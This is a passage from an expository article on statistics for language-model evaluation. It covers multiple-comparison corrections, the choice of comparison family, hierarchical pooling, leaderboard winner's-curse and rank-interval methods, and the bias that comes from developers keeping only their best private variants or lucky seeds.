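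Of the 15 pairs, five were significant without correction and three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three, Mistral-7B-v0.1's 3.8-point lead over Yi-6B, was significant in the paired tests but not when Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between subjects and between questions separately. The mixed-effects p-value was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. He concludes that the result depends on which of two defensible analyses a researcher picks.

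However, 0.0033 is Bonferroni's cutoff, 0.05/15. Two other pairs had already passed it, so Holm's procedure compares this pair's p-value of 0.0034 with 0.05/13 = 0.0038, and the pair passes. All three differences therefore survive Holm's correction under either analysis.

A mistake in the statistical model would have mattered more. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a version that accounted for subjects but not for individual questions, which gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between models rather than 1.30. With the larger standard error, only the gap between the best and worst models would have remained significant.

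### What belongs in the family

Every correction depends on m, the number of comparisons in the family, so a team can change its results by changing which comparisons it counts. The team should define the family before seeing the data and include every comparison that could have led it to make the claim.

If the team planned from the start to test whether the flattering book reviews increase sycophancy, and would report the answer either way, that claim has a family of one. If the claim is that certain variants differ from the baseline in sycophancy, the family has eight comparisons. A claim about which traits one particular dataset changed has a family of 12. If the team looks through the whole table of variants and traits and reports whatever stands out, the family has 96. (Some statisticians would correct for none of these, or would fit a hierarchical model instead.)

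The 96 tests can form twelve families of eight, one for each trait, or a single family. With a separate Holm correction for each trait, the two smallest p-values in the sycophancy example pass, but each trait then has its own 5% chance of a false positive. If no dataset has any effect and the traits' errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive somewhere in the report is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. That is acceptable if each trait concerns a separate question for a separate reader, but not if the abstract will feature whichever trait gave the most striking result.

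In a single family of 96, the first Holm threshold is 0.05/96, or about 0.0005, so even the p-value of 0.001 fails unless at least 46 comparisons on other traits pass first. A reasonable compromise is to name sycophancy as the main trait in advance, give it a family of eight, and treat the other 88 comparisons as exploratory.

With Benjamini-Hochberg, pooling makes the results for one trait depend on the results for the others, because each finding loosens the threshold for the rest. If all 88 comparisons on the other traits have p-values above 0.05, none of the sycophancy results pass. If 40 of those 88 have p-values below 0.001 and the rest are above 0.05, four of the sycophancy results pass, even though the sycophancy data are the same. A team could exploit this by adding traits that are certain to shift. With 44 findings in total, a false discovery rate of 5% would allow about two to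 be false on average. Both could be among the four on sycophancy, so controlling the rate across all traits doesn't support a claim about one of them.

The family also includes comparisons that the team ran but didn't report. Suppose the team drops the two variants with p-values of 0.20 and 0.60 because they showed nothing interesting, then corrects for only the remaining six comparisons. This omission raises the number of significant differences from two to three under Holm and from five to six under Benjamini-Hochberg.

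In *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) describe software from IBM Research that can compare all pairs of systems, the first system with the rest, or each system with the next. They warn that the last two options, which involve fewer comparisons, are valid only if the user ordered the systems before looking at the scores, for example by number of parameters.

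Their default correction is a variant of Holm's that replaces α/m with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). They state that it works under any dependence, but Holm derives those thresholds only for independent tests and notes that they add little power. For eight comparisons at α = 0.05, the first threshold rises from 0.00625 to 0.00639, so there is little reason to give up the standard Holm method, which is valid under any dependence.

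The nine-model ranking that Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs comes from the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. The ranking uses accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, and scores range from 69.4% to 89.9%. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B's over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over GPT-4o (0.8).

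All five significant gaps have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036, and the other three all have 0.065. The 0.0036 is almost certainly a limit of the method. Chandrahas computed p-values by shuffling the model labels many times and counting how often chance produced a gap at least as large as the real one. With N shuffles, the smallest p-value this can give is 1/(N + 1). The paper doesn't state the number of shuffles, but 10,000 would give a minimum of about 0.0001, which becomes 0.0036 when multiplied by 36 in the adjustment. Mixtral 8x22B's lead of 6.2 points over GPT-3.5 Turbo is about 12 standard errors, so its true p-value is far smaller than 0.0036, which is best read as an upper limit.

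The repeated 0.065 comes from Holm's rule that an adjusted p-value can't be lower than the adjusted value for a smaller raw p-value. The paper describes this backwards, as a larger adjusted value carrying over to smaller raw p-values. The usual normal formula gives raw p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps, so all three would be significant without correction. The smallest is just above its Holm threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so the procedure stops without testing the other two.

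These three ties would probably disappear with per-question results. Chandrahas had only each model's overall accuracy, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. He acknowledges that if the same questions tend to be hard for every model, a paired test could only reduce the number of ties. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's example, all three raw p-values would fall to about 0.002 or less, and all eight gaps would pass the correction.

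### When the claim is that there is no relationship

Corrections reduce the risk of claiming too many differences, but they don't protect against wrongly claiming that there is no difference, and can even make that claim look stronger than it is.

Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) built *ProactBench*, a benchmark that tests whether a model acts on needs a user has implied but not stated. One of its three scores, Recovery, measures whether the model offers something useful and specific after the user has signalled that the task is finished. They argue that Recovery captures something existing benchmarks miss. To test this, they calculated the correlations among their three scores and six standard benchmarks across 16 models, which gives 36 pairs.

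| Correlations | Tests | Significant uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |
| Recovery with the six standard benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A stricter significance threshold makes any correlation harder to detect, so it would produce more zeros whether or not Recovery was distinctive. Harfi and colleagues nonetheless treat the zero in the last column as the statistical version of their claim that Recovery adds a different signal. Holm's procedure stopped after 26 findings, when the threshold was 0.05/10 = 0.005. With only 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to pass that threshold. Recovery's average correlation with the six benchmarks was fairly strong at 0.51 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.71).

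The paper contains better evidence for the claim elsewhere. The standard benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average, and the 95% interval for the gap between that figure and Recovery's average correlation with them runs from 0.08 to 0.57. This interval compares the two averages directly and excludes zero, so it supports the conclusion that Recovery is less closely tied to the standard benchmarks than they are to each other. Its lower end is close enough to zero that the difference could be small.

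## Must every comparison be corrected?

Bonferroni correction removed five of the invented team's six significant differences in sycophancy, and even Benjamini-Hochberg removed one. Some of those differences may have been real. Because corrections can remove real differences, several epidemiologists have argued against correcting at all, most bluntly Rothman (1990) in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*.

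### The case against routine correction

Rothman writes that correction protects against false positives but causes researchers to miss more real effects. He also points out that running more tests doesn't make any one of them less reliable. If a null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of rejecting it, however many tests the researcher runs.

Rothman objects more deeply to the "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything in the data. Empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws, so he would rather follow some false leads than miss an important one.

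Perneger's main objection in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) is that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. With the same data, the sycophancy variant's p-value of 0.007 would be significant if the team had trained only that variant, but it is not significant after Bonferroni correction because the team trained eight. Perneger thinks researchers should usually just describe which tests they ran and why.

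Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that Bonferroni doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis, which says that every effect is absent. It limits the chance of a false positive whatever the mix of real and absent effects. Uncorrected testing is also a problem when only some effects are absent, since with just two true null hypotheses the chance of at least one false positive is already nearly twice the intended 5%.

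Rothman's view that real effects are everywhere may fit fine-tuned models quite well, since training on almost anything shifts their behaviour a little. But suppose a dataset raises sycophancy by 0.1 points and the standard error is 2 points. If the measured difference is significant, it will be at least 39 times the size of the true effect, and 44% of the time it will point in the wrong direction. Reporting it would mislead readers even though the null hypothesis is false.

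To avoid missing real effects, Frane recommends collecting enough data or, if that isn't feasible, holding back claims until a larger study confirms them. In response to Perneger's complaint, Frane says that the choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of sample size. Treating each test in isolation is also an extreme choice of family.

Perneger is still right that a reader who cares about one variant shouldn't get a different verdict because the team trained seven others. This is a reason to choose the family of comparisons to match the claim, but it doesn't justify skipping the correction when a team searches all eight variants for something to report.

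### Does each claim need only its own test?

Rubin (2021), in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, argues more carefully that the need for correction depends on the claim being made. He uses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one for green. Rubin says that the claim "green jelly beans are linked to acne" needs no correction, because it rests on a single test. The claim "jelly beans of one or more colours are linked to acne" does need one, because a significant result for any of the 20 colours would have supported it.

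In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) criticises researchers who correct their significance thresholds for multiple testing and then discuss each result separately. He argues that the correction reduces their statistical power and protects only a joint claim that they never make. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), he holds that the error rate of each separate decision stays at 5% even if the researcher makes other decisions without reporting them.

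Goeman (2022), in a published review of Rubin's 2021 paper, replies that the family-wise error rate isn't only about the joint claim. Even if two of the 20 colours do cause acne, uncorrected tests still have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive, compared with 64% if none does.

Goeman also points out that Rubin's rule can allow a claim while forbidding another that logically follows from it. Suppose the smallest of the team's eight p-values for some other trait is 0.02. The team may claim that the dataset with that p-value changed the trait, because 0.02 is below 0.05, but not that at least one of the eight datasets did, because 0.02 is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625.

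As in Gelman and Loken's argument, the right error rate depends on what the team would have reported if the data had been different. Rubin's 5% is right for a claim about the flattering book reviews that the team would have reported whatever the data showed. Rubin is also right about each hypothesis considered separately, but if the team reports whichever differences look striking, readers see hypotheses that the team chose using the data, and they need to know how often such a report contains a false claim.

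Goeman allows that uncorrected tests might be defensible if the researchers presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis. The team could therefore publish all 96 uncorrected p-values in a table, as long as it didn't single out the smallest in the abstract.

Rubin and Frane disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If a team names one main comparison in advance and reports other tests only as description, neither would correct the main comparison for those other tests. They also agree that a claim that at least one of the 96 differences is real needs correction. Frane adds that planning comparisons in advance does not by itself exempt them from correction. If the team named all 96 in advance, it should still expect 4.8 false positives when no dataset has an effect. *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) describes both condemning all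 corrections and demanding them almost everywhere as unjustifiable extremes.

### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Safety testing is the best case for relaxing a correction. If a test wrongly suggests that a new model helps with harmful requests more often, the developer wastes some time on further checks, but if the test misses a real increase, the developer may release the model. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the best significance threshold is very small when real effects are rare and false positives are relatively serious, and larger in the opposite case.

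Suppose the invented team investigates every significant difference among its 96 comparisons. Each real change is harmful and 5.6 points in size, and the standard error is 2 points.

| Real harmful changes | Threshold | Missed on average | False alarms on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 96 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 of 96 | 0.05/96 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 96 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| 1 of 96 | 0.05/96 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

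With four real changes, Bonferroni prevents about 4.6 false alarms but misses 2.2 more harmful changes. The team should therefore leave the tests uncorrected if missing a harmful change is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. With only one real change, a miss would have to be about nine times as bad.

The team can also use the loose threshold to choose which comparisons to repeat. With four real changes, it would flag about eight differences. The team could then repeat those eight comparisons with new training runs and prompts, and correct for eight tests. A real change would pass both stages 42% of the time if the second stage used as much data per comparison as the first, and 71% of the time if it used twice as much. A Bonferroni correction for the original 96 tests would detect it only 25% of the time.

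A strict correction can also benefit a developer that would prefer to find no increase in harm. If four changes were really harmful and the tests were independent, a Bonferroni-corrected report would still show no significant increase in harm about 31% of the time.

To claim that a variant is safe on all twelve traits, the team should reverse the null hypothesis. For each trait, it sets a limit in advance and tests whether it can rule out an increase in harm above that limit. If it calls the variant safe only when all twelve tests succeed, it doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. A variant that exceeds the limit on any trait would have to pass that trait's test to be called safe, which happens at most 5% of the time. Frane makes the same point about medicines that must succeed on every outcome to be approved.

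### Pulling noisy estimates together

In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) propose changing the estimates instead of the significance threshold. They fit a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution. The centre and spread of that distribution determine how much to trust an extreme result.

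Write y for an observed difference and s for its standard error. Let μ be the average true difference across comparisons, and τ the standard deviation of the true differences. If everything follows a normal curve, the best estimate of the true difference is

μ + (y − μ) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction is always below 1, so the formula pulls each estimate towards the common mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling. Suppose that one variant scores 8 points above the baseline, with a standard error of 4, and that true differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The fraction is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the estimate falls from +8 to +1.6.

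Shrinking the estimate this much is reasonable because a true difference of 8 points would be four standard deviations from the mean, whereas chance errors of that size are common. With these figures, about seven of 96 comparisons would show an observed difference of at least 8 points in either direction. If the standard error were 1 point instead of 4, the fraction would be 0.8 and the estimate would fall only to +6.4.

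| Analysis of the 8-point difference | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One uncorrected test | +8.0 | +0.2 to +15.8 |
| Bonferroni for 96 comparisons | +8.0 | −5.9 to +21.9 |
| Hierarchical model | +1.6 | −1.9 to +5.1 |

As Gelman and colleagues explain, classical corrections widen an interval without moving its centre, while partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. Here the pooled interval is also the narrowest, because it uses information from the other comparisons about which effects are plausible.

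Pooling also addresses the exaggeration that comes from reporting only large differences. If the assumptions hold, the true differences behind observed differences of +8 average +1.6, so it doesn't matter that the team noticed this one because it was large. Reporting effect sizes instead of p-values wouldn't remove the exaggeration. When a reader of his blog suggested that multiple comparisons don't affect effect size estimates, Gelman (2008) replied that anyone who doesn't use partial pooling does have to worry about them.

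The team must estimate τ. If the observed differences have a variance of 20 and their squared standard errors average 16, the remaining 4 is the estimate of τ², which gives τ = 2. With only eight variants on one trait, this estimate would be rough. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a stated range of plausible values for τ, and averages over the values that fit the data. Using all twelve traits adds information, but the team must then decide whether a point of sycophancy is comparable with a point of refusal.

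The results also depend on three assumptions that can fail in an evaluation:

- The team has no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. If it designed one dataset to make the model flatter people, pooling that variant with seven innocuous ones could hide the very effect it was looking for.
- The true effects follow the assumed distribution. If most datasets do nothing and one does a great deal of harm, a normal curve will shrink the harmful one too much.
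- The errors are independent, or the hierarchical model accounts for their dependence. If the baseline scores 3 points too low by luck, all eight differences rise by 3 points, and so does the common mean. The formula then pulls the estimates towards the wrong value.

Partial pooling doesn't by itself guarantee any family-wise error rate. If μ is zero, a pooled 95% interval excludes zero when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × √(1 + s²/τ²) standard errors. This threshold is 4.4 standard errors in the example above, stricter than Bonferroni's 3.47 for 96 tests. But the pooled threshold doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, and it approaches the uncorrected 1.96 as τ grows.

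Suppose 80 of the 96 true differences are zero and the other 16 are 15 points, half of them upwards and half downwards. Then τ is about 6 points, and with a standard error of 2 points the threshold is only 2.06 standard errors. The team would get about three false positives on average, and would have a 96% chance of at least one if the tests were independent. The large real effects raise the hierarchical model's estimate of τ, so it barely shrinks the estimates of differences that are truly zero. Pooling protects best when true effects vary little, which is where Gelman and colleagues say multiple comparisons are a particular concern.

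Ecologists have also questioned whether pooling is sufficient. Ogle and colleagues (2019) note that researchers lack a clear procedure for dealing with multiplicity in the hierarchical Bayesian models used in ecology. A team that needs a guaranteed error rate should still use Holm's correction or simulate how often its hierarchical model produces false positives.

### Hierarchical models of language model scores

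*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their software estimates the probability of a correct answer for each language model, subject area and benchmark, pooling information across these levels. They recommend it especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, which can happen when one attempt at a task costs hundreds of dollars.

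Estimating everything simultaneously in one statistical model doesn't by itself justify their claim that users needn't correct for multiple comparisons. An ordinary regression can estimate 96 differences at once, and without pooling it would produce as many false positives as 96 separate tests. Any protection must come from the shrinkage or from the rule for declaring a difference.

Their rule is fairly strict. They conclude that two language models differ when the models' 95% intervals don't overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, this requires a gap of at least 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0056. That is close to the Bonferroni threshold for nine comparisons, but their threshold stays the same even with 900 comparisons.

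Their rule for equivalence is harder to defend. They treat two language models as equal when one interval lies entirely inside the other. If one interval runs from 30% to 70% because data are scarce, and the other runs from 62% to 66%, the models count as tied even though one could be more than 30 points worse.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (t = 6.02), and BoolQ, a reading benchmark (t = 5.18). The hierarchical model also favoured GPT-4o on both, with intervals of 47–53% against 34–40% on DS-1000 and 80–83% against 75–78% on BoolQ. Each of these two benchmarks had at least 1,000 questions, so the hierarchical model could shrink the estimates only slightly. Both t-test results would remain significant after any of the usual corrections for four comparisons.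 The example shows that the methods agree when evidence is plentiful, but not that pooling can replace correction when evidence is scarce.

Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional error bars are much narrower than their own and could lead to overconfidence. But the conventional bars in their comparison show one standard error, while their own show 95% intervals, which should be about twice as wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions, so the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 44% to 50%, compared with 44% to 49% for theirs.

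The overall scores did differ. Claude scored about 47% on coding and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two area scores. A simple average of the two area scores would also give 66%, so the gap comes from how the areas are weighted.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report known as AI 800-3. They fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A mixed model can estimate each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution.

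The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy determines which error bars are right. Suppose a language model always answers 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 100. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because repeating the test would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points, because another 200 questions might include more or fewer that it can answer.

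The usual formula gives 3.5 points whether the evaluator is estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found that the formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but averaging several answers to each question gave narrower intervals, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. All three methods produced similar estimates. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

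A mixed model can also show what kind of extra data would help. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On Penguins in a Table, which involves simple tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On Formal Fallacies, which involves judging logical arguments, the questions varied less in difficulty and the answers to each one were less consistent. Repeating questions would therefore help more on Formal Fallacies, while Penguins in a Table needs new questions.

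None of this corrects for multiple comparisons. Pooling the difficulties of questions doesn't pull the language models' scores towards each other. The 22 models form 231 pairs on each benchmark. If the evaluator estimates each model's ability separately and the models are equally good, testing all those pairs at the 5% level would still produce about 11.6 false positives. Narrower intervals help to detect real differences, but they don't reduce the expected number of false positives.

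## Can a report say which model is best?

Someone choosing from a table of 22 models wants to know whether the top model is the best, not how all 231 pairs compare. Calling it the best still means comparing it with every other model in the table, because the claim is false if any of them has a higher true score. A report that names a winner should therefore state its family of comparisons, as *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recommends.

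Most reports that show any uncertainty give each model its own 95% interval. This interval describes the uncertainty in that model's score, not in its lead over the others. The 95% guarantee also applies only if the reader picked the model before seeing the scores, so it does not apply to a model picked because it scored highest.

### How lucky is the winner?

If ten models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the chance that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the chance for one model. Setting this to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, so x ≈ 1.50. The top score is therefore at least 1.5 standard errors too high half the time, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

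| Equally good models | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | Chance that the winner's own 95% interval misses its true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 72% |

If all ten models have a true accuracy of 70% on a benchmark with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, and the highest score will average 73.2% if the models' errors are independent. The 3.2-point excess shrinks when the models answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps every model. A correlation of r between the models' errors multiplies the excess by √(1 − r), so with r = 0.5 the highest score averages 72.2%.

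Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess, known as the winner's curse, on real leaderboards. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked all the models on those tasks, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and multiplied it by √(268/500) to allow for the smaller sample. Subtracting the resulting estimate of 0.9 points lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

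That is only about half a standard error, probably because the models share tasks and most of the 173 are not close to the top. But it is large compared with the progress that leaderboards report. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and his co-authors checked their method by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 points after.

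### Which models could be the best?

Correcting the winner's score doesn't show whether the best model won. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this with data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across resampled sets of prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the data, whereas a reader might expect 95% from 95% intervals. These errors may matter less in practice than the rates suggest. If twenty models are within a tenth of a point of each other, the wrong pick is at most a tenth of a point worse than the best.

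The remedy it proposes is an older method called multiple comparisons with the best, which returns a set of possible winners. One version works like this:

1. Draw a new set of questions of the same size, with replacement, keeping every model's result on a question together. Repeat this several thousand times.
2. Take one model, A. In each new set, calculate how much each rival's lead over A has changed from its value in the real data, and record the largest change in a rival's favour.
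3. Find the 95th percentile of these largest changes. This is the margin by which luck could plausibly put A's best rival ahead if A were as good as all of them.
4. Rule out A if its best rival leads by more than this margin in the real data.
5. Do the same for every other model, and report the ones that remain.

With enough questions, the set contains the best model at least about 95% of the time. The method rules out the best model only if chance puts a rival ahead of it by more than the margin, which happens at most about 5% of the time. Ruling out any other model is never an error, so testing many candidates requires no further correction.

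Suppose the invented team wants to know which of its nine conditions refuses the most harmful requests. The refusal rates are 78, 76, 75, 74, 72, 71, 70, 69 and 66%. If the conditions' errors are independent and normal, and each difference has a standard error of 2 points, the team can rule out any condition more than 2.38 × 2 = 4.8 points below the highest rate. That leaves the four conditions above 73.2%. Tukey's test for all pairs has a margin of 6.2 points and would leave five. The team could call the first condition the best only if it had ruled out the other eight.

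On real leaderboards the sets can be much larger. In *The Leaderboard Lottery*, the 95% sets for many benchmarks contained between 8 and 35 models. The models in such a set may differ in quality, but the benchmark has too few questions to separate them.

Resampling the questions and counting how often each model comes first fails when models are nearly tied, because it treats the observed gaps as real. A model that led by luck keeps that lead, on average, in the resampled sets. Step 2 avoids this problem by using only how the gaps change under resampling. Xu's method reduces it by drawing fewer tasks, which makes the noise from resampling much larger than the noise in the original gaps.

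### Intervals for ranks

In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, rank intervals based on simple resampling contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were.

Neuhof and Benjamini's alternative uses paired tests with Holm's correction to find which rivals are significantly better than each model and which are significantly worse. If two of the other eight models are significantly better and three are significantly worse, the model's rank interval is 3rd to 6th. The guarantee covers one model at a time, and they warn that it doesn't support selection after ranking, which includes looking up the interval of whichever model came first.

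A model's average over many subjects can also hide large differences between them. In a related analysis of MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* found that models' ranks vary substantially from one subject to another. The model with the highest average might therefore be a poor choice for law.

One way to predict a model's rank in a new subject is to calculate its rank interval in each existing subject, discard a few of the most extreme endpoints, and combine the rest. With MMLU's 57 subjects and a 10% allowance for unusual subjects, the combined interval would run from the second-best of the intervals' best ranks to the second-worst of their worst ranks. Adding more subjects doesn't make such intervals narrower, because a new subject can differ from the existing ones no matter how many there are.

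People also check leaderboards while results are still coming in. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times as results arrived. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler for every ordered pair of models (A, B). Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each question that A will outscore B. If A is no better than B, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, however often the evaluator checks. Nine models form 72 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require 72 × 20 = 1,440 units before declaring A better. Khosravi and Huo's exact method declares at least as many differences as Bonferroni, because it uses the requirement that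 the pairwise results fit into a single ranking. The evaluator must fix the list of models beforehand.

### Variants that never reach the table

All these methods take the list of models as given. But a developer may have tested many versions and submitted only the best.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected. (Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard.)

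In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best of 20 private variants scored about 50 points more than a single submission would. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, but both figures can't be right, because the best of ten should gain less than the best of 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. LMArena estimates that the boost is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

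Much of this disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of gain, real differences between variants and luck in measuring them. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10. The top variant of 20 will score about 50 points above the average variant, with about 43 of those points real and 7 due to luck. LMArena is right that testing many variants helps developers find their best model. But it also gives them an advantage over a rival that could submit only once, so the leaderboard would be a poor guide to which developer usually makes better models.

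Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. With standard errors of about 11 points, two scores for the same model would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can submit a model twice and keep the higher score benefits from this noise.

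The Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that developers could still use the scores to choose which model to release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, still allows multiple private variants, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones would still leave it about 6.6 points too high. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias immediately.

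Readers usually can't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026) ask in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* how many there could have been without undermining a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because trying near-identical models gives fewer chances of a lucky high score. In their illustrations, 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

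The similarity is easy to misjudge. Five related models had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions in two benchmarks, but only 0.46 in the average of the two benchmark scores. The correlation was lower in the average because the models agreed less on the smaller benchmark, which had 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the average's random variation.

For most claims, the number of hidden variants hardly matters because the lead is not significant anyway. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the leads were significant assuming the developer had tried nothing else, and one of those would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three variants. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after all their adjustments. It would also pass a one-sided Bonferroni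 test for 27 attempts, which requires 2.90 standard errors.

### Choosing a lucky seed

Researchers can select among training runs just as developers select among variants. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) simulated this for training that adds random noise to protect the privacy of the training data. They fine-tuned one image classifier with 500 different seeds at each of several privacy levels. They then drew ten runs at random, presented the best three as a new method, and compared them with three random runs presented as the baseline. Every apparent improvement was false because all the runs used the same method.

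In 1,000 repetitions, a paired t-test found a significant improvement between 141 and 191 times, depending on the privacy level. Bao and Bindschaedler would have expected about 50 if they had chosen all the seeds at random. Under a common rule of thumb, a method is better if its mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. That rule was wrong between 345 and 402 times.

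If scores follow a normal curve, the best three of ten runs average 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean. Their scores also tend to be close together, which makes the method look more consistent than it is. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained a classifier on the same images from scratch, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 to 0.9 points. Reporting only the best three of ten seeds would therefore add roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points to its accuracy.

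Choosing the best seed can be legitimate if the claim is only about the resulting model. The invented team could train five models on one dataset, release the least sycophantic, and describe it accurately after testing it on new prompts. But it couldn't credit the dataset with that model's low sycophancy, since another run on the same data would probably be more sycophantic. With privacy-protecting training, choosing the best seed is never legitimate, because the privacy guarantee depends on random seeds.

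### Testing the winner again

A fresh evaluation removes the selection bias only if it resamples the source of randomness that may have favored the winner. For example, a team that chose a model by its score on 200 prompts needs to test it on new prompts. If the team instead chose a training method by its best seeds, it needs new training runs, because testing the same runs on new prompts would leave the bias in place.

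The new score is then an unbiased estimate for the winner, but claiming that the winner is best also requires new scores for its rivals. *The Ladder* (2015) describes such a test for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. It used paired tests, with a correction for multiple comparisons, to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine on private data. The small differences between two ways of ranking the top ten were not statistically significant.

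When a fresh evaluation is too expensive, developers can disclose every attempt instead. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. If every score were published, readers could count the attempts and apply a correction themselves.

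## When are questions, repeated answers and judge scores not independent?

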